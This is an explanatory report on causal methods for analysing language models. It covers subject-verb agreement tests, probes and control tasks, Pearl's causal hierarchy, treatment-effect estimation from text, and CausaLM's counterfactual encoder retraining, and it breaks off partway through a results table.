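# Causal analysis of language models: causal NLP, causal probing and their use on code models

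## Agreement tests, probes and the limits of correlation

Causal analysis of language models is a set of methods for finding out why a language model produces its outputs. A researcher changes one thing, such as a word in the input or a number inside the network, keeps the rest the same, and measures how the model's prediction changes. The methods come from causal inference, the study of how to establish cause and effect from data and experiments. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with programs that handle human language, began applying them to neural networks in the late 2010s. Many of their experiments concern subject-verb agreement in English. Others have since applied the same ideas to models of source code.

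Tests of grammatical behaviour and small classifiers called probes came before the causal methods and are still in use. The causal methods are easiest to understand as a response to the questions these tools leave unanswered.

### What a language model computes

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the most common kind, which takes a sequence of words and outputs a probability for every word that could come next. Before training, its predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) so that the error would be smaller in the same context. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics"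 into "ling", "u" and "istics".

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a left-to-right model of this kind. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked model, trained to fill in blanked-out words using the words on both sides. To see which verb GPT-2 predicts, a researcher supplies the beginning of a sentence and reads off the probabilities for the next word. For BERT, the researcher supplies the whole sentence with the verb blanked out.

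BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, using the vectors from the layer below. This vector is the token's representation at that layer. Each number in it is an activation, and the unit that produces it is a neuron. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns weights to the tokens it can reach and passes on a weighted mixture of their vectors. For example, just before a verb, a head may put most of its weight on a subject much earlier in the sentence. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) lists GPT-2 Small with 12 layers, each with 768 neurons and 12 heads, and GPT-2 XL with 48 layers, each with 1,600 neurons and 25 heads. Both BERT and GPT-2 are small by present standards, and GPT-3 already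 had 9,216 heads in all. Most of the founding experiments nevertheless used one or the other, in BERT's case largely because it was widely available.

### The agreement test

Finlayson and colleagues use the sentence "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins." The verb has to be "is" because the subject is "key", even though the plural "cabinets" is right beside the verb. "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number and can mislead the model. In the test, a researcher gives the model "The key to the cabinets" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The model passes if "is" is more probable.

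Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took this as evidence about syntax because word order alone is not enough to get agreement right reliably. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so a model that only counts short word sequences cannot get agreement right in general. A simple rule such as "agree with the most recent noun" does better, but it fails when that noun is an attractor, which differs from the subject in number. To choose "is" reliably after "the key to the cabinets", a model has to identify "key" as the head of the phrase, which depends on the phrase's structure rather than the order of its nouns. Linguists had long used such dependencies to argue that people represent sentences as hierarchical structures. Linzen and colleagues wrote that success by a network would be "highly suggestive"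 of a similar ability, but they did not call it proof.

Their own network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads one word at a time. They drew about 1.35 million training and test cases from Wikipedia and trained the network directly to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases. This low rate partly reflects how easy most natural sentences are, since a version that saw only the common nouns of each sentence erred in just 4.2% of cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did far worse, and its accuracy fell below chance on the hardest sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone was not enough to learn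 agreement.

That conclusion did not hold for transformers. As Millière recounts, Yoav Goldberg reported in 2019 that BERT was nearly perfect on the same task and that its accuracy did not noticeably decline with more attractors, though BERT also receives the words after the verb, which the LSTM did not. Gulordava and colleagues had already tested recurrent networks on grammatical nonsense, made by swapping the content words for random ones of the same grammatical form. The networks lost only a little accuracy, so familiar word pairings cannot explain all of their success. The test is still used. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses sentences with up to three attractors and replaces real subjects with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs".

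A correct answer on an agreement test does not establish how the model arrived at it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) tracks agreement through the training of Pythia models, a family of openly released left-to-right models, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are" because "is" is the more frequent word. Then they became sensitive to the word just before the verb, and accuracy on singular subjects with plural attractors dropped sharply. Only later did accuracy improve across the board. After "the key to the cabinets", a model in the frequency phase chooses "is", in the next phase it leans towards "are", and by the end it tends to choose "is" again. The early and late answers are the same, but different computations produce them. Michaelov and Arnett call their study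 exploratory, and it covers only English sentences with prepositional phrases, but one such case is enough to establish the point.

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that all the transformers it tested reproduced the main attraction effect known from human readers. All but two also predicted an effect that human readers had not shown, for ungrammatical sentences with plural subjects. Agreement tests show what a model does but, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, not how it does it or which of its components are responsible.

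### What a probe can and cannot establish

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's internal representations. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher labels the nouns in a set of sentences as singular or plural, runs the sentences through the model without changing its parameters, and stores each noun's representation at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe on some of these labeled vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest. If accuracy is high, researchers usually conclude that the layer encodes number.

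Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this with BERT and a linear probe:

*p*(singular | **r**) = σ(**θ** · **r** + *b*)

Here **r** is the representation, a vector of 768 numbers. Training sets **θ**, a vector of 768 weights, and *b*, a constant. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probe therefore predicts grammatical number from a single direction in the space of representations. For nouns, and for verbs left visible, it removed nearly all uncertainty about grammatical number at every layer.

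Such results may arise because the probe has learned the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that a flexible enough probe, with enough training data, can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. They built control tasks to gauge how much a probe contributes. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can only identify each word and memorise its tag.

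They tried this on ELMo, a recurrent model that preceded BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe memorised arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real ones fell by a tenth of a point. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between accuracy on real and random tags was wider at the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

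*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language because they give each word the same tag everywhere, whereas "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. A pure memoriser therefore does best on them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts instead of a separate classifier scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Hewitt and Liang's measure, which is the size of this gap, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. It seems that a control task can expose an overpowered probe, but that the size of the gap does not rank probes reliably.

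Even when a probe correctly shows that a representation contains some information, the model may never use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained some sentence encoders on this set and others on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both for tense. For one type of recurrent encoder, the probe scored 82.8% when the encoder was trained on the all-past data and 82.9% when it was trained on the ordinary sample. Guessing would score 50%.

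Much of that tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. With random starting vectors, both scores fell to about 63%, still above chance and still nearly equal. In a cleaner, artificial test, the encoder had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. They conclude that a probe cannot pinpoint what a model relies on, and that failing to find a property can be more informative than finding it. Their encoders were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers, but the problem carries over. Millière cites later work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties from a model's representations (a method called amnesic probing) and found that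 an easily decodable property need not have much effect on predictions.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), a probe for syntactic links between words was less accurate when the noun next to the verb matched the subject in number, and when the sentence had more prepositional phrases. Nearby nouns can mislead a probe much as they can mislead a model, so a researcher who sees only the probe's error cannot tell whether it comes from the probe or the model. Lasri and colleagues note that a property must be extractable for the model to use it, but being extractable does not mean the model uses it.

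### Three levels of causal question

A probe's accuracy measures a correlation, which the input alone could explain here. The word "key" in the input gives its representation features that a probe classifies as singular. The same word also raises the probability of "is", perhaps by a route that doesn't involve those features. The input is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces a correlation between them. The remedy is an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or an internal state to observe its effect on the output.

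In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. He argues that information from one level cannot answer questions from a higher one. The sentence about the key and the cabinets gives an example of each level.

Association concerns *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that *x* was observed. A researcher could collect ordinary sentences and record how often the model prefers "are" when the last noun before the verb is plural. Even a high rate may reveal little about the influence of a word like "cabinets", because people who write about several keys may well write about several cabinets too. Whether the subject is singular or plural would then affect both the last noun and the verb.

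Intervention concerns *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* when someone sets *x*. Now the researcher rewrites the sentences so that the last noun is plural whatever the subject is, records the model's preferences, and repeats the exercise with a singular noun. The subject no longer has any say in the number of the last noun, and the difference between the two runs is an effect of that noun. (Where nobody can make the change, it is sometimes possible to calculate its effect from observations, given assumptions about which variables influence which.)

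The highest level of Pearl's causal hierarchy is the counterfactual, which is what the output, text or representation would have been if one factor had been different and the rest the same. Pearl writes *P*(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′) for the probability that the outcome would have been *y* under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened. Suppose a model reads "The key to the cabinets" and wrongly gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A counterfactual question is whether "is" would have had the higher probability if "cabinets" had been "cabinet". This question is about one sentence and one error, so an average over other sentences can't answer it.

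In medicine, direct experiments cannot answer such questions because, as Pearl notes, nobody can take a patient who received a drug and run the trial again without it. A researcher can nearly do this with a language model by editing the word and running the model again, since the parameters stay fixed and the same input yields the same probabilities, apart from small numerical variation. The upper two levels, intervention and counterfactuals, are therefore close together for language models, because averaging many such reruns gives the effect of the intervention. Some doubt that the boundary between the two levels is sharp in any case. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that the two levels differ strongly in a technical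 sense.

In practice, the harder part is keeping "the rest the same". Michaelov and Arnett note that for some verbs in their study, the singular form ("admires") takes two tokens and the plural ("admire") takes one. Changing such a verb from singular to plural therefore also shortens the input by one token.

### Where one can intervene

The easiest place to intervene is the text. Finlayson and colleagues replace a subject such as "author" with "authors" and measure how far the relative probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms shift. Because the edit can change everything the network computes from that word onwards, the shift indicates how much the subject's number affects the output, but not where in the network the effect arises.

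To locate the subject's influence inside the model, researchers run the model on the edited sentence, record one neuron's value, and set the neuron to that value while the model processes the original sentence. If the verb probabilities change, part of the subject's influence passes through that neuron, which makes it a mediator.

But a network may spread a property such as number over many neurons, none of which matters much alone. Lasri and colleagues therefore intervene on a direction in the representation, given by the weights **θ** of their probe. They remove the part of the vector that lies along this direction, repeat this with newly trained probes until no probe of that kind can recover number, and then check whether BERT still chooses the correct verb form. They use the probe only to find where number might be encoded, and test this with the intervention.

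Finally, a researcher can replace a whole activation vector, for instance by swapping the representation of "key" at some layer for that of "keys". This doesn't require guessing which neuron or direction carries grammatical number, but it also changes whatever else the vector encodes. If "are" then becomes more probable than "is", the researcher knows that some difference between the two sentences affects the predicted verb through that layer and position, but not yet which property of the vector is responsible.

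## Causal effects of text: estimands, assumptions and graphs

To measure how much a word or an activation affects a model's output, a researcher must define the effect and state the assumptions needed to estimate it from data. Statisticians developed these definitions and assumptions for fields such as medicine and economics long before language models existed. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) is a survey that applies them to text. It covers causal NLP, the use of formal causal inference both to estimate effects that involve text and to analyse NLP models.

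### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Feder and colleagues imagine an online forum where users can show a male or female icon with their posts. The owners want to know whether the female icon changes the number of likes a post receives. Suppose the male icon is the default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write posts that attract more likes. Experience is then a confounder, so posts with the female icon will get more likes on average even if no reader notices the icon.

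A structural causal model states these assumptions as equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. With *X* for the author's experience, *T* for the icon (1 for female, 0 for male) and *Y* for the number of likes, the forum's model is:

*X* = *f*₁(*ε*₁)

*T* = *f*₂(*X*, *ε*₂)

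*Y* = *f*₃(*X*, *T*, *ε*₃)

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, in this case *X* → *T*, *X* → *Y* and *T* → *Y*. The graph must be acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, because an arrow only means that one variable may affect another, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect.

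The operator do(*T* = 1) replaces the second equation with *T* = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Every post now carries the female icon, whoever wrote it, so experience no longer influences the icon but still influences the likes. *P*(*Y* | do(*T* = 1)) is the distribution of likes in this altered forum. *P*(*Y* | *T* = 1), by contrast, is the distribution of likes among the posts that carry the female icon in the original forum, all of which were written by experienced users.

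A counterfactual concerns a single post. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the outcome of an intervention that gives one variable a new value while all the noise terms keep theirs. To compute it, one works out which noise values fit what happened to the post, changes the icon, and runs the equations again. In this framework, "the rest the same" therefore means that the noise stays the same, while anything that depends on the changed variable may change with it.

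### The average treatment effect

The same ideas have a second notation, called potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is the number of likes a post would receive with the female icon and *Y*(0) the number it would receive with the male one. The icon is the treatment. An estimand is the quantity a researcher sets out to estimate, and the most common one is the average treatment effect (ATE), the mean difference in outcome between treating every unit and treating none:

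ATE = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

E stands for the average over all posts. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the same average within a subgroup *G*, such as posts about politics:

CATE = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *G*]

The two can differ considerably. If the female icon increased likes in one half of the forum and reduced them by the same amount in the other, the ATE would be zero even though the icon affected likes in both halves.

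Each post has only one icon, so the owners see only one of *Y*(1) and *Y*(0). Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. No amount of data removes it, so any estimate of the ATE requires assumptions about the unobserved outcomes.

### Three assumptions and a short proof

Feder and colleagues list three assumptions. **Ignorability** requires the treatment to be independent of the potential outcomes, written *T* ⊥ *Y*(*a*) for *a* = 0 and *a* = 1. This differs from independence between the icon and the likes a post actually received, which under ignorability would mean that the icon has no effect. Choosing each post's icon by coin flip guarantees ignorability. Where users choose their own icons, we can hope only for conditional ignorability, *T* ⊥ *Y*(*a*) | *X*, which means that among users with the same experience, the choice of icon is unrelated to how many likes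 the post would get under either icon. This assumes that *X* includes every confounder.

**Positivity** requires 0 < *P*(*T* = 1 | *X* = *x*) < 1 for every value *x*, so both icons must be possible at every level of experience. The forum as described violates positivity because no newcomer uses the female icon, so the icon's effect on newcomers' posts cannot be estimated from the data. For positivity to hold, some newcomers would also have to switch to the female icon.

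**Consistency** requires that if a post receives treatment *a*, its observed outcome equals its potential outcome *Y*(*a*). This fails if the treatment has unrecorded versions, for instance if the female icon is sometimes red and sometimes blue and the colour affects likes. It also fails if one post's icon affects another post's likes. Assigning icons by coin flip ensures ignorability and positivity, but it does not ensure consistency.

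Where all three assumptions hold, three steps turn an average over outcomes that nobody fully observed into one that anybody with the data can calculate:

E[*Y*(*a*)] = E_X[ E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*] ]

 = E_X[ E[*Y*(*a*) | *X*, *T* = *a*] ]

 = E_X[ E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = *a*] ]

The first line averages within each level of experience and then across the levels, weighting each by its share of all posts. This is arithmetic and needs no assumption. The second line restricts each level to the posts that had icon *a*. Conditional ignorability permits this, because within a level those posts are representative of the rest. The third line replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, which consistency permits, and positivity ensures that every level contains posts with icon *a* to average. The last expression is the adjustment formula. The ATE is its value for *a* = 1 minus its value for *a* = 0.

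### The formula at work

Suppose a researcher suspects that negation confuses a text classifier. In a set of 1,000 documents, half are long. Negation occurs in 80% of the long documents and 20% of the short ones. The classifier is right on 50% of long documents and 80% of short ones, whether or not they contain a negation.

| | Long documents | Short documents | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 400, of which 200 right | 100, of which 80 right | 56% |
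| Without negation | 100, of which 50 right | 400, of which 320 right | 74% |

The raw figures suggest that negation costs the classifier 18 percentage points. The adjustment formula instead weights the two lengths by their share of all documents, which is one half each:

With negation: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%

Without negation: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%

The adjusted effect is zero. Documents with negation have lower raw accuracy only because most of them are long.

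The answer of zero depends on a causal graph in which length influences both the presence of a negation and the classifier's accuracy. Suppose instead that negation makes documents longer, because writers who negate a claim go on to explain themselves. Length would then be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove the effect that negation has through length. If nothing else confounded the comparison, the total effect of negation would be 18 points. The table is identical in both cases, so a researcher needs to know how people wrote the documents to choose between zero and 18. Once the researcher has chosen a graph, a procedure called d-separation determines which variables to adjust for, but it can't reveal a confounder that the graph omits. The results of docode, a method for explaining code models that adjusts for properties of programs, depend on a graph in the same way.

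### Text as confounder, outcome or treatment

Feder and colleagues divide causal NLP into two lines of research. One uses NLP to estimate causal effects involving text. The other uses causal ideas to make NLP models more robust, fair and interpretable. Most of this report belongs to the second, but the first shows how easily text violates the assumptions of causal inference.

When text is the confounder, for example because a post's topic affects both the author's icon and the likes, researchers extract the topic with a language model and adjust for it. The extracted features must capture all the confounding, and nobody can test whether they do. The features can also capture so much that positivity fails. If a post's wording reveals the author's icon, hardly any posts with that wording carry the other icon.

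Text can be the outcome in a causal study, for example when moderators want to know whether suspending users for a week makes their later posts less toxic than suspending them for a day. If an algorithm learns to group posts as toxic or non-toxic from the posts under study, each user's measured outcome depends on how long every other user was suspended. This violates consistency even when moderators assign suspensions at random. The remedy is to develop the measure on one part of the data and estimate the effect on another. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes* (2026) notes that most work still uses text in roles other than the outcome, and proposes learning the relevant feature of the outcome from the causal contrast.

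Finally, text can be the treatment, for instance when a researcher asks whether second-person pronouns make readers report a post as offensive. Posts with many such pronouns may also be less polite, so the researcher has to separate the effect of the pronouns from that of politeness. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) explain that a rich numerical representation of the text predicts the treatment perfectly, which violates positivity, while a poor one misses confounders. They therefore remove the information about the treatment from the representation and adjust for what is left. In simulations that combined real text with known effects, this gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full representation.

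### Invariance and sensitivity

The second line of research starts from classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons. In another of the survey's examples, a medical centre trains a classifier to diagnose a condition from doctors' notes. The notes come from several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how their doctors write. The classifier learns to use formatting that identifies the hospital, and it fails on notes from a new hospital.

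An **invariance test** changes something that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. In the example, this would mean rewriting a note in another hospital's style without altering the clinical facts. A **sensitivity test** makes the smallest change that should alter the correct answer, such as replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review, and checks that the prediction changes too. A classifier needs both tests, since one that gives the same answer to every input passes all invariance tests. Older classifiers did poorly on sensitivity tests. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, found that a conventional classifier's accuracy dropped by 10% to 37% on counterfactual texts written by people. They recovered much of the loss by adding counterfactuals to the training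 data, which they generated automatically by swapping words for their antonyms and reversing the label.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the idea behind invariance tests an exact form. Let *f* be the classifier, *Z* the factor that should not matter, and *X*(*z*) the text as it would have been had *Z* taken the value *z*. (*X* now stands for the text.) The classifier is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

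*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all *z* and *z*′.

Checking this directly requires the note that the same doctor would have written about the same patient at another hospital, and no such note exists. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived a consequence that one can check in ordinary data. If the true label *Y* is a cause of the text, every counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies

*f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*.

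The doctors' notes are such a case, because the diagnosis shapes what the doctor writes. The condition then requires that, among patients with the same diagnosis, predictions do not vary with the hospital. Requiring plain independence, *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, would be a mistake, because a good classifier should diagnose the disease more often at a hospital that sees more of it.

The condition can change when the text is a cause of the label. For example, the text of a product review influences whether readers vote it helpful. If *Z* and *Y* are associated only through a confounder, and not through how the data were selected, an invariant classifier satisfies *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, without conditioning on *Y*. The causal direction is not always obvious. In *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, Jin (2024) sorts common NLP tasks into causal, anticausal (where the label causes the text) and mixed, and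 treats the direction in sentiment analysis as something to discover from data.

Choosing the wrong condition can make a classifier more sensitive to irrelevant factors. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In one experiment, they used reviewers' scores as labels and altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions under the correct, conditional penalty and 2.8% under the best version of the other penalty. On real product reviews where the label came first, the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the irrelevant factor than no penalty did.

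Even the correct condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, a change of hospital style turned some positive predictions negative and an equal number of negative ones positive. The distribution of predictions for each diagnosis would stay the same, so the classifier would meet the condition even though the style changed its predictions for individual patients.

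If *Z* is gender or race, counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, which means that the prediction for a person would be the same if that attribute were different. Feder and colleagues note that some scholars doubt whether one can meaningfully intervene on race, and others propose testing invariance to observable proxies such as names.

### When the model itself is the subject

Explaining a trained model's outputs is easier than explaining behavior on a forum, because a researcher can rerun the model on an edited text. As Feder and colleagues put it, "the causal system is the predictor itself". In the negation example, the researcher would add or remove a negation in each of the 1,000 documents and compare the classifier's outputs on the two versions. Document length could not confound the comparison, because the researcher would decide which version contains the negation,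 regardless of length. The adjustment formula would therefore be unnecessary.

Toker and colleagues define the effect of a concept *C*, such as a job applicant's experience, on a model *f* in the same way as an ATE:

CaCE = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)]

CaCE stands for causal concept effect. The individual effect for a document is the model's output on the counterfactual text minus its output on the original.

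The difficulty is now in producing the right counterfactual input rather than in obtaining the output, since the model can process any text. Consistency is again a problem because the same edit can be made in many ways. For example, a writer can negate a sentence with "not", "never" or "hardly", and each may affect the model differently.

### Whether an edit changes only the intended concept

Part of the uncertainty is about what to edit. Feder and colleagues give the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but it is unclear whether "congress" should become "parliament". The answer depends on whether the writer's country influences only the spelling or also the subject matter. Edits can also introduce new shortcuts. If people who have to rewrite sentences without negation all use the same alternative wording, a classifier can learn to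 rely on that wording.

Language models make it easy to rewrite a text, but not to control exactly what changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *RATE* on reward models, which score the quality of responses and help to train chatbots. They had GPT-4o change one attribute of a text and leave everything else alone, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. One film review, which was full of typos, began with a vowel and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, the score rose to −5.6. Simply comparing the two scores would attribute the two-point rise to the first letter, although corrected typos may explain some or all of it.

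Reber and colleagues corrected for this by having GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time, back to its original attribute. The second rewrite again began with a vowel but no longer had the errors, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as expected. They also took reviews that began with a vowel and added errors to a growing share of their words. The estimate from single rewrites drifted away from zero, but the estimate from double rewrites did not.

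The correction works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. It would fail, for example, if GPT-4o made texts more formal when removing an attribute but not when restoring it. Reber and colleagues concede that judging the quality of a rewrite remains subjective, because there is no true counterfactual to compare it with.

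Toker and colleagues avoid the comparison by writing the structural causal model themselves. Its equations set the concepts in a document, such as a CV, and a language model turns those concepts into text. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, let the change spread to the concepts that depend on it, and have the language model rewrite the document with the same noise and without choosing words at random. The effect on the classifier is then exact, but only for synthetic documents and the causal graph that Toker and colleagues chose. It also includes the effects of every concept that changed, whereas Reber and colleagues wanted everything except the target attribute to stay fixed. These are different estimands, so the two methods could give different answers about the same concept without either being wrong.

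### Later surveys

*Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework of Feder and colleagues to models that generate text, and adds reasoning and image input to its topics. Like *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (Ma, 2024), it also covers the reverse direction, in which researchers use a language model to help with causal inference, for example by asking it which of two variables causes the other. This is separate from studying what causes the model's own outputs. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) also describes work in both directions, and considers its impact on causal inference still limited but likely to be profound.

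Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways to explain a model: intervening on its input, intervening on its internal components, and trying to summarise its workings as a causal graph. Jin draws a similar line between behavioural interpretability, which perturbs inputs and observes outputs, and intrinsic interpretability, which alters internal states. Feder and colleagues had already described internal interventions as a way to avoid writing counterfactual texts, which is difficult. Their examples include CausaLM, which retrains an encoder to forget a concept, and mediation analysis, which traces an effect through individual components. Like rewritten texts, these interventions can change more than the researcher intends.

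## Measuring a concept's effect with edited texts and retrained encoders

Suppose a classifier predicts the star rating of a restaurant review, and a researcher wants to know how much the comments about food affect its predictions. The researcher can measure this directly by rewriting those comments, leaving the rest of the review unchanged, and comparing the predictions on the two versions. The difference for a single review is the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE).

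The hard part is writing a second review that differs from the first in only one concept. Researchers have used templates, human editors and text generators, but all three can fail.

### Templates, hand edits and generators

A template is a sentence with one or more gaps, such as "[name] feels excited". Replacing "Sara" with "Dan" in the gap changes the person's gender without changing the other words. However, templates cover only a narrow range of sentences. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) note that the sentences in Winogender, a template-based dataset for measuring gender bias, all have very similar structures. An effect measured on such sentences may be larger or smaller in ordinary text.

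People can edit any text, but they are slow and expensive, and they often change more than they should. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews. One worker, asked to add a complaint about noise to "At the heart of it, this is a HOTEL restaurant", wrote "At the heart of it, this is an extremely loud restaurant". Most raters gave the original three stars and the edited version one star. The edit also removed the remark about the hotel, which may explain some of the drop.

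Some concepts are hard to edit. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) give the example of a doctor's wordy style in clinical notes. Replacing long words with shorter synonyms might also change the medical content, and no test can show in advance whether it will. They also judged that the text generators of the time could rarely produce realistic text, let alone change only one concept. Language models now write fluently, but they still make unrequested changes, such as the typo corrections that Reber and colleagues found.

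### How CausaLM works

Feder and his co-authors changed the encoder, the part of the model that turns a text into vectors, instead of editing the text. Their method, CausaLM, retrains the encoder to forget a concept and measures how much the classifier's predictions change.

The main example is a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. A researcher suspects that it relies on adjectives. A liberal columnist who writes about a conservative politician may choose harsh adjectives and also express disapproval in other ways. The politician is then a confounder, because the columnist's view of the politician affects both the adjectives and the rest of the article.

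The researcher first draws a causal graph of the concepts that shape the text. These include the treated concept, whose effect the researcher wants to measure (here, adjectives), and control concepts, which the encoder should keep (here, the politician). The method assumes that the treated concept could change while the others stay the same. This assumption fails if one concept determines another. In a clinical note, for example, a diagnosis of depression may determine the recommended treatment, so it makes little sense to change the diagnosis and keep the recommended treatment.

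**The extra training.** Next, the researcher takes a copy of BERT and continues its original training, in which it predicts masked words and judges whether one sentence follows another. Two more tasks join these, so that the full loss is:

*L* = *L*(masked words) + *L*(next sentence) + *L*(control concept) − *λ* *L*(treated concept)

Training lowers the loss, so the minus sign pushes the encoder to make the treated concept harder to predict. A small classifier on top of the encoder is trained as usual to predict that concept, but an extra layer multiplies its gradient by −*λ* before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes in the direction that increases the classifier's error. This is called adversarial training, and *λ* sets its strength. The control task's gradient is not reversed, so it pushes the encoder to keep the control concept.

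In the experiment on adjectives, Feder and colleagues masked every adjective and an equal number of other words, and the adversarial task was to tell which masked words were adjectives. The control task was to label the parts of speech of all the other words.

**The effect estimate.** The researcher then trains two classifiers for the task of interest, one on the original BERT and one on the retrained copy, and runs both on the same test texts. For each text, the researcher adds up the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If one classifier gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The average over *n* texts is the estimated effect:

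TReATE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₖ | *p*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) − *p*ₖ^CF(*x*ᵢ) |

TReATE stands for textual representation-based average treatment effect. *p*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of class *k* for text *x*ᵢ, and CF marks the classifier built on the retrained encoder. Because the estimate uses absolute differences, it gives the size of the effect but not its direction.

### CausaLM against known effects

To test the method, Feder and colleagues needed texts with known counterfactuals. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from product and film reviews, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they expanded an existing set of templates into 33,738 sentences, each labeled with a mood such as anger or joy. To make the counterfactual of "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", they replaced "Sara" and "she" with "Dan" and "he" for gender, or "Sara" with "Nia" for race.

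Each dataset had three versions, called balanced, gentle and aggressive. In the balanced version, the concept had almost no correlation with the label for gender and race, but kept its natural correlation for adjectives. The gentle version added a weak correlation and the aggressive version added a stronger one. A classifier could learn to exploit these added correlations.

| Concept | Version | Effect from counterfactual texts | CausaLM | Raw comparison | INLP |
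|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | – |
| | Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
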